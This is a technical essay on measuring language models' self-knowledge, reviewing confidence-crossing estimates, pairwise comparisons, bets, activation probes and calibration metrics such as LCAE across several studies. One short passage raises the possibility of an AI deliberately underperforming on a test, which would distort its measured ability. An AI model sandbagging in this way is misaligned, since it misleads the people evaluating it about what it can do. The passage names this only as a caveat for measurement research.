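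Participants in the study by Jansen and colleagues rated the difficulty of the grammar questions as 5.6 out of 10 for themselves and 6.2 for other people, but the analysis used only the predicted scores. Including the ratings would have required another assumption, because nobody knows how they convert to log-odds.

### What the crossing point avoids

Self-predicted ability doesn't depend on how the analyst divides the error. Stated confidence is 50% when s − γb − λ = 0, so

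θ* = (s − λ)/γ = α/κ

and g has dropped out. All four explanations in the first table give a θ* of 2. This also means that the name "self-predicted ability" promises slightly too much, because θ* combines what a model expects of itself with what it expects of the items. For deciding which tasks an agent will wrongly accept at even stakes, the combination is what matters.

Estimating the ability gap from the difficulty at which the confidence line crosses 50% assumes that a stated 50% means 50%. Boldness only changes how far confidences are from 50%, so it doesn't move the crossing point. But if the model's log-odds of confidence are always too high by h, the line crosses 50% at a difficulty that is too high by h/κ. For example, a model that states 60% when it means 50% has an h of 0.41. With κ = 0.5, that bias alone would account for 0.8 of an apparent ability gap of +1.

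The ability gap also depends on the AI making an honest effort. If it deliberately underperformed, its measured ability would fall and its accurate self-predictions would look like overconfidence in any of these models.

A slope near zero makes the crossing point hard to estimate and also magnifies the effect of such habits. With κ = 0.05, the same habit would move the crossing point by 8 units. Because κ = gγ, the slope can be near zero either because the model barely distinguishes between the items (γ near 0) or because the number it states barely depends on what it believes (g near 0).

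In the tests by Xu and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet (February 2024) was nearly as confident on hard questions as on easy ones. It answered 29% of expert-level physics questions and 90% of high-school biology questions correctly. Its accuracy and calibration error imply that, when it gave its confidence along with each answer, it stated about 84% confidence on the physics and about 90% on the biology. Its physics accuracy was already close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the data contain no questions near the difficulty at which its confidence would fall to 50%. But when the researchers asked how many of ten questions it could answer correctly, without asking for the answers, its confidence on expert physics was at most 43%, though its accuracy had barely changed. Much of the 84% must therefore have come from the way they asked, so neither number can safely be treated as a pure measure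 of belief.

### Asking about someone else

One way to get more information is to ask the model how another model would do on the same items. If it takes each item to be equally hard for both, then

confidence in itself: logit c = g(s − γb − λ)

confidence in the other: logit c′ = g(o − γb − λ)

difference: logit c − logit c′ = g(s − o)

where o is the ability it attributes to the other model. Perceived difficulty cancels, and the sign of the difference shows which of the two it rates higher.

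The clearest comparison is with a model of equal ability, because any difference predicted between the two is then an error. Suppose the model whose predictions about itself follow the line 1 − 0.5b predicts the same line for the other model. It overestimates both equally, so its error isn't specific to itself. If it predicts the line 0.5 − 0.5b for the other model, it wrongly rates itself as more able.

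When a model is compared with a weaker one, misjudged difficulty can look like self-flattery. Take the case in which items look too much alike (s = 1, λ = 0, γ = 0.5, g = 1), and suppose that the model correctly estimates the weaker model's ability as 0. Its confidence crosses 50% at difficulty 2 for itself and at difficulty 0 for the weaker model. The ability gap is then +1 for itself and 0 for the weaker model, even though it has judged both abilities correctly.

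Predictions about other test-takers can't distinguish a model that overrates everyone's ability by one unit from one that underrates every item's difficulty by one unit, because each prediction depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. The ability scale has no fixed zero for the same reason, but here the ambiguity is in the model's own judgements.

Some evidence of this kind exists for language models, but none of it comes from comparing a model with a named model of equal ability. In *Strangers to Themselves*, models predicted higher capability scores for themselves than for "capable AI agents in general". AI agents in general have no measured ability, so we can't tell whether that difference was justified. Across the study's tests, models also ranked the items differently under the two versions of the question, so perceived difficulty wouldn't have cancelled out completely.

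*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) had models compare their own answers with those of other models. Stronger models overestimated how often their own answers were better (one put it at 73% when the true figure was 66%), and weaker models underestimated it. Strong models may be biased towards their own answers and weak models against theirs, but a general tendency to exaggerate real differences would produce the same pattern.

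The description of the other test-taker matters too. Xu and colleagues found that models stated more confidence when told to answer as an expert and less when told to answer as a layman, though their accuracy stayed about the same. Describing the other test-taker as "an older, smaller model" might therefore be enough to lower the predictions.

### When people judge an AI system

The most direct test of the assumption that items are equally hard for both used human participants. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, the participants estimated their own score and the score of either another person or an "AI system". The AI answers came from language models of the time, chosen to match the people's accuracy on each topic. Two-thirds of the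 participants learned both real scores after every set.

Without this feedback, participants expected the AI to score 3.0 points more than they did and another person to score only 0.8 more. With feedback, they adjusted within four to six sets, but at the end they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

Kelly and colleagues then fitted three linked models. Each one derives a person's self-assessment from their real performance and connects it to their assessment of the other. The three connections come from Kumar and colleagues' earlier study. The table shows the average log-probability that each model gave to participants' next estimates of the other's score, so numbers closer to zero are better.

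| Account | Person, with feedback | AI, with feedback | Person, no feedback | AI, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same difficulty, different ability | −2.00 | −2.18 | −1.89 | −1.72 |
| Both unrelated to one's own | −2.13 | −2.13 | −2.07 | −1.77 |
| Both the same as one's own | −2.69 | −3.36 | −2.68 | −5.80 |
| All scores equally likely | −2.56 | −2.56 | −2.56 | −2.56 |

Sharing the difficulty clearly improves predictions of how people judge others. With feedback, it gave the participants' actual estimates about 14% more probability than the unrelated account did. For judgements of AI, sharing made the predictions about 5% worse with feedback and 5% better without it. Kelly and colleagues conclude from the results with feedback that people's view of themselves matters less when they judge an AI. The table supports this only weakly, but the raw scores are also consistent with it. Participants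 without feedback who thought they had done badly on a set also expected another person to do worse, but their expectations of the AI hardly changed.

A language model might likewise assume that different things are hard for people and for itself, so difficulty is more likely to cancel out if the comparison is with a similar language model. The comparison may also need to be topic by topic, because Kelly and colleagues predicted people's judgements better when they allowed a separate perceived ability for each of the four topics.

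The lead that people perceived accurate AI systems to have over them, o − s, ranged from 1.2 to 1.7 depending on the topic, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for equally accurate people. This perceived lead could still be a belief about difficulty rather than ability. Kumar's thesis points out that an account in which both parties have the same ability, but the task is easier for one of them, would make similar predictions.

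The study also doesn't separate perceived ability from perceived difficulty in the self-assessments. Its equations for the other's score take both as given. Kelly and colleagues fitted each participant's self-assessments separately, with an individual λ, so the division between ability and difficulty depended on the priors. Suppose someone overestimates by 2 units on all four topics, and the priors for λ and for errors about ability both have a standard deviation of 1. With one overall ability, the most probable division is +1 for ability and −1 for difficulty. With a separate ability for each topic, the most probable division of the same overestimates is +0.4 for each ability and −1.6 for difficulty, because one large error about difficulty is more probable than four large errors about ability.

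### Ranking the items

An analyst can instead ask about difficulty directly. In a comparison of two items, perceived ability and any general error about difficulty both cancel:

logit P(item i judged harder than item j) = kγ(bᵢ − bⱼ)

The new parameter k measures how consistently the model's choices follow its perception of difficulty. This setup is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn the results of pairwise contests into scores. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) recommends Bradley-Terry for combining language models' judgements of exam questions because it doesn't require comparing every possible pair. With 400 items there are 79,800 pairs, but comparing each item with ten others takes 2,000 comparisons.

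Rankings can help to explain a flat confidence line. If a model ranks the items correctly but states 90% on all of them, the flatness comes from how it uses the confidence scale. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, ran a similar test on five models, including GPT-4, which in earlier work had stated a confidence of 0.9 on half of the questions. They showed each model pairs of questions with its own answers and asked which answer it was more confident about. Scores from these comparisons were better than directly stated confidence at selecting correct answers, by an average of 3.5%. They were also 1.7% better than combining repeated statements of confidence, though not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models therefore had some information about their answers that was missing from their stated confidence. The gains are small, so most of the flatness may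 have other causes.

This use of rankings assumes that the model bases its comparisons and its confidences on the same judgement. To estimate γ, the analyst would also have to know k. Rankings also cannot reveal an error in judged difficulty that is the same for every item, since judging every item one unit easier leaves the order unchanged.

When difficulty is measured in human time, the analyst can find that error by asking the agent how long each task would take a person. The agent in the earlier example has a real horizon of 2 hours and a self-predicted horizon of 4 hours. If it estimates that the 4-hour tasks take people 2 hours, it is giving itself even odds on tasks it believes are 2-hour tasks, so it is right about its ability and wrong about the tasks. If it estimates 4 hours, it is wrong about its ability. This assumes that the agent's confidence depends on its estimate of human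 time, which could fail if it expects some tasks that are quick for people to be hard for an AI.

### Offering bets

A model's choices can show what it believes without using the confidence scale. In the contract experiment, however, the models were risk-averse, so whether they accepted a contract depended on their attitude to losses as well as their confidence. A better bet lets the model choose between winning $1 if it solves the item and winning $1 in a lottery with a known chance q. Because the prize is the same, the model should choose the item when its own chance of success seems higher than q, whatever value it places on a dollar. Varying q then reveals the probability it acts on.

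On an item of difficulty 0, every explanation in the first table leads to a stated confidence of 73%. If g is 1, the model should switch to the lottery when q passes 73%. If g is 0.5, the model believes its chance is 88% and should switch when q passes 88%. Bets can therefore separate g from γ, and they would also reveal a habit of adding something to every stated confidence. Bets still give only s − λ, because a bet on an item pays the same whether the model trusts its own ability or thinks the item is easy. Adding estimates of human time would give λ, and all four parameters would then be known.

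Interpreting the model's choice between the item and the lottery requires assuming that it treats the stakes as real and cares only about the prize. But a language model can't spend the dollar, and training that rewards attempting tasks could make it prefer the item whatever the lottery's odds.

### Feeding results back

The last kind of extra data comes from telling the model its results during the test. These data are also ambiguous on their own, because after a run of failures the model's confidence on similar items will fall whether it has lowered its estimate of its ability or raised its estimate of their difficulty. The model's predictions of another model's performance on the same items can help distinguish the two, since they should fall only if the model has raised its estimate of the difficulty.

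This assumes that the model draws sensible conclusions from its results, and people often don't. In Kelly and colleagues' study, feedback did little to correct participants' estimates of their own scores. Those paired with a low-accuracy partner ended up predicting about the same score for themselves and the partner, although the partner scored about 3 points lower out of 12. Participants had less reason to estimate their own scores accurately, since the bonus of up to $2 depended only on their estimates of the partner.

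Feedback also changes the self-assessment that the analyst is trying to measure. This change can't be undone in people, but a language model can start again in a fresh conversation. The analyst can therefore record the model's predictions for itself and another model without feedback, then show it only its own results in one new conversation and only the other model's results in a second. The analyst can then compare how each kind of feedback changes both sets of predictions.

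## Does a model's confidence say anything about that model in particular?

Suppose all language models form the same impression of how hard an item is and differ only in how readily they say they can solve it. An analyst could still calculate each model's self-predicted ability from the difficulty at which its confidence crosses 50%. But that number would measure only how hard an item has to look before the model stops predicting success. A developer could raise it by training the model to express more confidence, without giving the model any more information about its own ability.

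Self-predicted ability could still rank models correctly if stronger models set higher thresholds, but Moran and Whiting found that models' average confidence was poorly correlated with their accuracy. Models that said yes more often to one set of confidence questions also tended to say yes more often to others (the typical correlation was about 0.5), which looks more like a general tendency to say yes than a judgement of ability. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Claude Fable 5 matched 94% of answers to the right author and stated 67% confidence, while DeepSeek V4 matched 23% and stated 88%. That study used only three texts, so it shows that thresholds can be badly wrong but not how often they are.

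### Testing what is left over

The joint model can separate a threshold from individual self-knowledge. The analyst first removes everything that the model's general confidence, the item's difficulty and the item's appearance can explain:

eᵢⱼ = logit cᵢⱼ − (αᵢ − κᵢbⱼ + fⱼ)

As before, fⱼ accounts for items that look easier or harder to models in general than they are. The leftover eᵢⱼ is positive when model i is more confident about item j than its own line and the other models' reactions would suggest. The test is whether this leftover helps to predict success:

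logit P(yᵢⱼ = 1) = θᵢ − bⱼ + ψᵢeᵢⱼ

If ψ is zero, the model's unusual confidence on particular items contains no information about its results. If ψ is positive, the model has individual self-knowledge.

The model with ability 1 and the confidence line 1.2 − 0.6b has a 50% chance of success on an item of difficulty 1, and the line predicts a stated confidence of 65%. Suppose it states 80% instead, and the item has no misleading appearance. The leftover, in log-odds, is 1.39 − 0.60 = 0.79. The chance of success is still 50% if ψ = 0, but it is 69% if ψ = 1. Self-predicted ability is 2 in both cases, so the ability gap can't distinguish a model with ψ = 0 from one with ψ = 1.

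A model that is strong in mathematics and weak in law, and whose confidence reflects both, will have a positive ψ if the analyst fits a single ability for it. This is self-knowledge, but only about subjects. Fitting a separate ability and confidence line for each subject shows whether the model also has self-knowledge about individual items. If most of the other models come from one developer, fⱼ will absorb whatever that developer's models have in common, including any self-knowledge they share.

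### Twenty models and six benchmarks

Nobody seems to have estimated ψ in a full joint model, but Moran and Whiting came close in a study that ran from February to April 2026. They asked 20 models from seven developers, the newest of which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve each item, and had them attempt the items separately. The answer was a plain yes or no, with a brief explanation. They used between 421 and 1,000 items from each of six benchmarks:

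- SQuAD, without the Wikipedia passages that normally accompany its questions
- MMLU-Pro, without the answer options
- LegalBench, on clauses in contracts
- MATH and Omni-MATH, on competition mathematics
- SciCode, on scientific programming

An ordinary correlation between yes-or-no answers can understate how closely two models agree about difficulty. Suppose model X says yes to 80% of items and model Y says yes to 40%, all of them items that X also said yes to. The two may judge difficulty identically, with Y applying a stricter standard, but the correlation between their answers is only 0.41. Moran and Whiting therefore used tetrachoric correlation, which Karl Pearson introduced in 1900 to estimate how closely the judgments behind such answers agree. The analysis has five steps.

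1. Assume that each model has an impression of every item, that these impressions follow a normal distribution, and that the model says yes when an impression exceeds its threshold.
2. Work out each threshold from how often the model says yes. X's threshold is 0.84 standard deviations below its average impression, and Y's is 0.25 above.
3. Find the correlation between the two sets of impressions that would make both models say yes as often as they do. If both accept 40% of items, the tetrachoric correlation is 1. If both accept 38%, it is about 0.6.
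4. Do this for every pair of models and extract the factors from the resulting table. The first factor is the single pattern across items that accounts for as much of the models' impressions as possible. With 20 models, it would account for 100% of the variation if all their impressions were the same, and for 5% if they were unrelated.
5. Shuffle each model's answers across the items and repeat the analysis 100 times, to see how large a factor can arise by chance.

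The table gives the results for confidence stated in advance. The last two columns show how closely the items' scores on the first confidence factor match their scores on the first factor of the models' results. An item is "contested" if between 10% and 90% of models solved it and between 10% and 90% said they could solve it.

| Benchmark | First factor | Second factor | Match with results, all items | Match, contested items |
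|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 55% | 29% | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 17% | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| LegalBench | 36% | 31% | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| MATH | 25% | 12% | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Omni-MATH | 36% | 21% | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| SciCode | 37% | 18% | 0.28 | 0.15 |

On the two general knowledge benchmarks, one shared impression accounts for about half of the variation in confidence. Moran and Whiting describe LegalBench in similar terms, but its first two factors are almost equal, which is weak evidence for a single sense of difficulty. They suspect that second factors are partly artefacts of models that answer yes to nearly everything or nearly nothing, because correlations for those models are hard to estimate. On the mathematics and programming benchmarks, the data violated the assumption that impressions are normally distributed, so they treat those factors as exploratory.

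A second factor shared by several models would not be evidence of self-knowledge. The variation in confidence that the shared factors don't explain could be individual knowledge or noise, and confidence data alone can't distinguish the two.

The last two columns show that the shared impression matches the results mainly because it picks out items that nearly all models solve or nearly all fail. On contested items, the match is weak or absent. Removing the easiest and hardest items lowers almost any correlation with difficulty, which explains part of the drop. The drop still matters, because users most need to know which model to trust on contested items.

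### Comparing models in pairs

Suppose Claude predicts that it can solve an item and Gemini predicts that it can't. If each model's confidence reflects its own ability, Claude should be more likely than Gemini to succeed. Moran and Whiting tested this for every pair of models by correlating the difference in confidence with the difference in results across items.

Writing P for a model's results and C for its confidence, the covariance behind such a correlation is

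cov(P_A − P_B, C_A − C_B) = [cov(P_A, C_A) + cov(P_B, C_B)] − [cov(P_A, C_B) + cov(P_B, C_A)]

The first bracket measures how well each model's confidence predicts its own results, and the second measures how well it predicts the other model's results. If Claude's confidence predicts Gemini's successes just as well as Claude's own, and the same is true in reverse, the brackets cancel and the covariance is zero. When the models are equally able, the effect of shared difficulty therefore cancels without anyone having to estimate it.

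The average rank correlation was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on Omni-MATH and 0.072 on MATH. To estimate the correlation if models shared no sense of difficulty, Moran and Whiting shuffled the items separately for each model but kept each confidence with its own result, which removes the second bracket. The correlation was then significantly higher on every benchmark except MATH, so most of the information in a model's confidence is about the item and applies to other models too.

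Even the small remaining correlation could arise without self-knowledge. Suppose two models estimate difficulty in the same way, but one is stronger and predicts success more often. On items of medium difficulty, the stronger model will tend to predict success and succeed, while the weaker one predicts failure and fails. This produces a positive correlation, although their predictions differ only in the threshold for predicting success. Moran and Whiting therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of models that had similar accuracy, using only items on which the two models differed. The correlation disappeared on every benchmark except MATH.

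The study is good evidence against a strong individual signal in yes-or-no answers, but it could have missed a weak one. Suppose two equally able models each solve half the items and say yes to half. Suppose also that shared factors account for 68% of the variation in their results and 55% of the variation in their confidence, as on SQuAD, and that those factors correlate at 0.59. If the remaining variation in confidence correlated at 0.2 with the remaining variation in results, the rank correlation in the pair test would be about 0.09. The 0.037 observed on SQuAD corresponds to a correlation of just under 0.1 between these remainders, before allowing for differences in ability.

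### The exception in mathematics

On MATH, the correlation between confidence and results persisted among equally accurate models. Moran and Whiting traced it to pairs in which one model had been trained to reason and the other had not. The median correlation was 0.129 in those pairs, but it was not statistically significant in pairs where both models or neither had this training.

The reasoning models often solved the problem before answering the confidence question, so they were reporting their confidence after the fact. Moran and Whiting detected this with a simple rule that flagged an explanation if it had at least three of five features, such as numbered steps, mathematical notation or phrases like "which gives".

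The signal may have vanished when both models could attempt the problem first because a model that works out a wrong answer is usually confident in it. Both models would then answer yes, and their confidence wouldn't show which is wrong. The detector also had no verified examples to learn from. The researchers checked a sample of its decisions by hand, and the difference between the two groups of models was large.

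### A model's own confidence against the consensus

A single yes or no doesn't show how close the decision was, so for each benchmark Moran and Whiting chose one or two middling models and asked each the same confidence question 20 times, with some randomness in its output. They used the share of yes answers as the model's confidence and compared it with the consensus, the share of all models that had said yes when asked once.

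| Benchmark and model | AUROC of own confidence | AUROC of consensus |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD, GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| LegalBench, Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| MATH, GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Omni-MATH, Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| SciCode, Llama 3.1 70B | 0.59 | 0.66 |

In every case, the consensus predicted a model's results at least about as well as the model's own confidence did. That is a strong reason to ask several models when deciding whether to trust an answer. But it doesn't prove that a model's own confidence adds nothing. Averaging over many models cancels their individual errors, so the consensus could predict better even if each model's confidence carried some information specific to that model. To rule that out, an analyst would have to check whether adding a model's own confidence to the consensus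 improves the prediction.

The models' explanations contained information that their confidence did not reflect. A simple classifier that counted features of the question and explanation, such as hedging words and length, had an AUROC of 0.79 on LegalBench, where the model's own confidence did slightly worse than chance. It also beat the model's confidence on MATH and MMLU-Pro, and on SQuAD for Claude 3 Haiku. Longer explanations tended to precede failures. But the classifier had an advantage over the models because it was trained on graded answers.

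### Other studies of what models say

*When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* tests how well one model's uncertainty predicts other models' failures. Its main experiments used two sets of 500 mathematics problems, HARP and E2H-AMC, and measured difficulty by the share of other models that failed. A model's stated probability of failure had rank correlations with this difficulty of 0.39 on HARP and 0.29 on E2H-AMC. The correlations were higher, at 0.47 and 0.39, when models instead rated how hard the problem would be for a strong AI model. They were higher still for how often a model's answer changed when the researchers reworded the problem (0.53 and 0.56) and for the length of its solution (0.57 and 0.49).

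These correlations persisted among problems that the model had answered correctly. For changes of answer after rewording, they were 0.42 and 0.55. The signals could still reflect the model's own chance of success rather than difficulty for others, because that chance can vary even among problems it answered correctly. It may have been 95% on one problem and 55% on another.

The study also shows that "shared difficulty" depends on which models are included. Across every possible split of eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings had a median correlation of 0.82 on E2H-AMC but only 0.46 on HARP. When rankings differ as much as they do on HARP, subtracting the models' average leaves noise that makes a real signal about an individual model harder to find.

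Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, reports modest evidence that a model's confidence reflects what that particular model knows. Eight models answered questions about 100 well-known and 100 obscure subjects while seeing a document that contained a false answer, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Among the obscure subjects, confidence was unrelated to how many people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page, but it had a correlation of 0.134 with whether the model had known the fact beforehand. Jeripity Venkata contrasts this with Moran and Whiting's conclusion that models mainly sense how difficult a question is in general.

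The comparison doesn't quite work, because page views are a poor substitute for difficulty. Many models can recall some obscure facts, while none can recall others, and the same correlation could arise if every model's confidence reflected that general difference. It could also arise if models that recall more facts are more confident overall, since the figure pools the models. Checking the figure against other models' results on the same facts would remove the first problem, and comparing confidence only within each model would remove the second.

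### What activations reveal

A model may have information about its own success that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, but that it could learn to use through training. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B on graded answers to MMLU questions, teaching each to predict both its own results and the other's. When the predictors could see the answers, Qwen was better at predicting both models' results, probably because it knew more of the right answers. When they saw only the questions, neither had a clear advantage in predicting its own results.

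Some of those figures are weaker evidence than they look. Llama predicted whether its own answers would be correct with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted whether Llama's would be with 78.2%. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have done about as well. Two predictors that do about as well as a constant guess can easily tie, even if one has useful information the other lacks.

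Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran a sharper test in *Masked by Consensus*, using probes of models' internal activations. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own activations after it had processed the question, and the others each used a different model's activations on the same question.

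On the full test sets, a model's own activations generally predicted its results no better than other models' activations did. Gemma was a partial exception on factual questions, but its activations were also unusually good at predicting the other models' results. Ashuach and colleagues argue that such tests can hide information specific to one model. The models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a probe that learned when Gemma succeeds would usually be right about Llama too.

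They therefore trained the probes on all questions but tested them only where one model had succeeded and the other had failed. On factual questions, a model's own activations now predicted its results better in all nine combinations of model and question set. This advantage began around the tenth to fifteenth layer and grew in later layers, as it might if it came from retrieving a particular fact. In mathematics there was still no advantage.

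The effect is small. In a version of the experiment that added the larger Qwen3-32B, the advantage on TriviaQA questions ranged from 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers. Calculated from the published figures, the AUROCs of the probes that read a model's own activations were only about 0.49 to 0.57 on these questions, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The test also puts the other model's activations at a disadvantage. If Gemma's activations contain information about Gemma's own success, a probe can use it to predict Llama's success when both models succeed or both fail, but the same information gives the wrong prediction when only one succeeds. Some of the advantage may therefore come from this information misleading the probe on Gemma's activations. The result is still informative, because Gemma's activations could mislead the probe only if they contained something specific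 to Gemma. But the size of the advantage doesn't measure how much each model's activations reveal about that model.

Much of the rest comes from familiarity with the subject. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over chance on the three factual sets.

### What a model's record shows

A third source of information is the model's history of graded attempts. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents XConf, a system that uses this history. After a model attempts a task and states its confidence, XConf finds 50 similar past tasks on which the same model stated a similar confidence, and calculates the fraction it solved. It then shows the model some of this record, asks for a revised confidence and averages the two figures. The researchers tested four models on nine benchmarks,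 including three that involve agents.

To check that XConf reflected more than task difficulty, they grouped tasks by how many of the other three models had solved them, then compared successes with failures only within each group.

| Measure | AUROC, all tasks | AUROC, same difficulty count |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Success rate on similar past tasks | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| XConf | 0.84 | 0.79 |

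XConf stayed above chance in 35 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it measures more than task difficulty. But three other models' results give only a coarse measure of difficulty, because tasks that all three solved can still range from trivial to fairly hard.

Grouping items by how many other models solved them only partly controls for shared difficulty. Suppose that, under the Rasch model, four equally able models attempt items on which their log-odds of success have a standard deviation of 2, and one model's confidence follows the shared difficulty perfectly but contains no information about that model in particular. Its AUROC would be 0.86 over all items and still about 0.76 among items that the same number of the other three models solved. An AUROC of 0.74 or 0.79 after this adjustment is therefore not enough to establish that a model's confidence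 contains information about that model in particular.

A better test is to replace a model's record with another model's record of the same tasks. This lowered AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on five of six benchmarks, so most of the useful information was common to both models, but some was specific to each. Part of the drop came from how the system matches tasks. On a programming benchmark, the drop shrank from 0.043 to 0.012 when the system matched past attempts only by the model's stated confidence and its reflections on its work.

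Xiao and colleagues also found that most of what predicts success is common to different models. They trained one predictor on the graded answers of eight models and compared it with eight predictors, each trained on one model's answers. The shared predictor was better for every model, by an average of 0.041 in AUROC. It had seen more examples, but those from other models would have helped little if each model failed in its own way.

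A record of a model's graded answers isn't self-knowledge in the sense that self-predicted ability requires. Anyone with the record can calculate a success rate, and the model needn't understand anything about itself. When Zhang and colleagues asked models for their confidence a second time without showing them the record, discrimination did not improve. When they graded answers against the model's own most common answer instead of the correct one, the record no longer helped identify confident mistakes, because earlier ones had been recorded as successes.

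### Where the findings conflict

Some of the apparent disagreements arise because the studies measured confidence at different times. Moran and Whiting asked models before they attempted an item, while XConf starts from the confidence a model states afterwards. An attempt can reveal a gap in the model's argument or a command that failed, and no other model has access to that evidence. Confidence stated after an attempt could therefore contain information about that particular model even if confidence stated beforehand contains none. In the joint model, information from confidence stated afterwards would appear in δ, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers to equally difficult items, and information from confidence stated beforehand would appear in ψ.

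The results for factual questions are also compatible, because Moran and Whiting studied what models say and Ashuach and colleagues studied their activations. A model's activations may weakly indicate whether it can retrieve a fact, even if the model doesn't use that information when asked how confident it is. The two studies also used different models. Ashuach and colleagues probed models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, while most of Moran and Whiting's 20 models were larger commercial systems whose activations outsiders can't inspect. Nobody has tested both stated confidence and activations for individual knowledge on the same models and questions.

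In mathematics, the two studies agree if we exclude what a model learns by working on the problem. Probes detect no model-specific signal in activations from before the model starts its solution, and the model-specific signal in stated confidence seems to come from models that have already worked on the problem.

Evidence for self-knowledge also comes from models' predictions of their own behaviour. Ashuach and colleagues describe earlier work in which models trained to predict their own hypothetical choices did so more accurately than other models trained on the same behaviour, though mostly in simple settings. But a model that predicts its own answers perfectly may still fail to predict whether they are correct.

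Researchers still disagree about whether the confidence a model states before answering contains a weak signal about that model in particular, or none. A leftover correlation of 0.1 would be hard to detect with single yes-or-no answers. It would hardly help a user choose between two models on one question, but it would matter more to an agent making thousands of such choices. For the models tested so far, self-predicted ability is best read as a threshold on a largely shared estimate of difficulty.

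## How does the latent approach compare with calibration metrics in practice?

A calibration gap is simple to calculate, but estimating ability and self-predicted ability requires several models, shared items and a statistical fit that may fail. The extra work is worthwhile only if the latent estimates improve decisions or help researchers answer questions that they can't answer with simple metrics. Few studies have tested whether they do, and the language-model measure closest to a joint model is hard to interpret.

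### The Latent Confidence Alignment Error

In June 2026, Chen and colleagues proposed the Latent Confidence Alignment Error (LCAE). It compares a model's confidence with the chance of success that the Rasch model gives it, instead of with its actual results. They fitted the Rasch model to the answers to their 100 medical questions before asking the 20 language models how likely each answer was to be wrong. In terms of success instead of error, which gives the same number, the measure is

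LCAE = −(1/n) × Σ [Pᵢ × ln cᵢ + (1 − Pᵢ) × ln(1 − cᵢ)]

where Pᵢ is the model's Rasch probability of solving item i and cᵢ is its stated confidence. On each item, the model gets its lowest and best score by stating c = P.

Chen and colleagues also tried two ways of improving the scores. The first, a difficulty hint, gave the model the average Rasch probability of getting the question wrong across all test-takers. The second, reflection, let the model choose to review its diagnosis step by step. The table shows the results for three of the models.

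| Model | Ability | LCAE | With reflection | With hint | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.68 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.45 | 4.13 | 5.87 | 1.59 | 1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.63 | 1.31 | 1.42 | 1.02 | 1.08 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had similar abilities, but Gemini's LCAE was almost four times GPT-5's. Across all 20 models, the hint lowered LCAE by an average of 0.67, while reflection alone had no significant effect. Neither changed the models' ability significantly. Chen and colleagues conclude that capable models don't necessarily assess themselves well, and that information about difficulty helps them more than reflection does.

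### What LCAE rewards

A model whose confidence always equals its Rasch chance of success still scores 0.50 on an item it has an 80% chance of solving and 0.69 on one it has a 50% chance of solving. This floor depends on the model's ability. If every question had difficulty 0, the floor would be 0.44 for a model as able as GPT-5 and 0.65 for one as able as Claude Sonnet 4.5. That difference of 0.21 is most of the 0.25 difference between their actual scores. The floors would be closer if the questions varied in difficulty, but they would rarely be equal. Subtracting each model's floor from its score would fix this, because perfect agreement would then score zero for every model.

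The scores are also surprisingly bad. Lower is better, and a model that stated 50% on every question would score 0.69 if the scores use natural logarithms. Chen and colleagues list 28 scores for the seven most capable models, and the best is 0.87. They don't give the base of the logarithm. If it is 2, a constant 50% would score 1, and 23 of the 28 scores would still be worse.

One possible reason is that LCAE penalises models for recognising their mistakes. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving an item, gets it wrong and realises this when it looks at its answer. If it states 5% confidence, its LCAE is 2.41. If it doesn't notice the mistake and states 80%, its LCAE is 0.50. The Brier score, by contrast, is better when the model notices the mistake (0.0025) than when it doesn't (0.64).

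The table compares two models that each solve 80 of 100 such items.

| Stated confidence | LCAE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every item | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| 95% on every right answer, 5% on every wrong one | 0.99 | 0.0025 | 1 |

The second model predicts exactly which of its answers are wrong, yet its LCAE is twice the first model's and close to GPT-5's 1.06. GPT-5's score could therefore come from either poor or good self-assessment.

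Asking for confidence before the model answers would remove part of this problem, because the model would have no answer to inspect. But a model may also correctly predict that a particular item suits it. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) extends the Rasch model to allow for items that suit some models more than others. It gives every model and every item a position in a two-dimensional space, and the chance of success falls as the distance between them grows. Suppose the Rasch model gives a language model a 50% chance on an item, but its real chance is 88%. LCAE counts the model's self-knowledge as error, giving a score of 1.13 for correctly stating 88% and a better score of 0.69 for stating 50%. In a full joint model, δ and ψ would measure this kind of self-knowledge.

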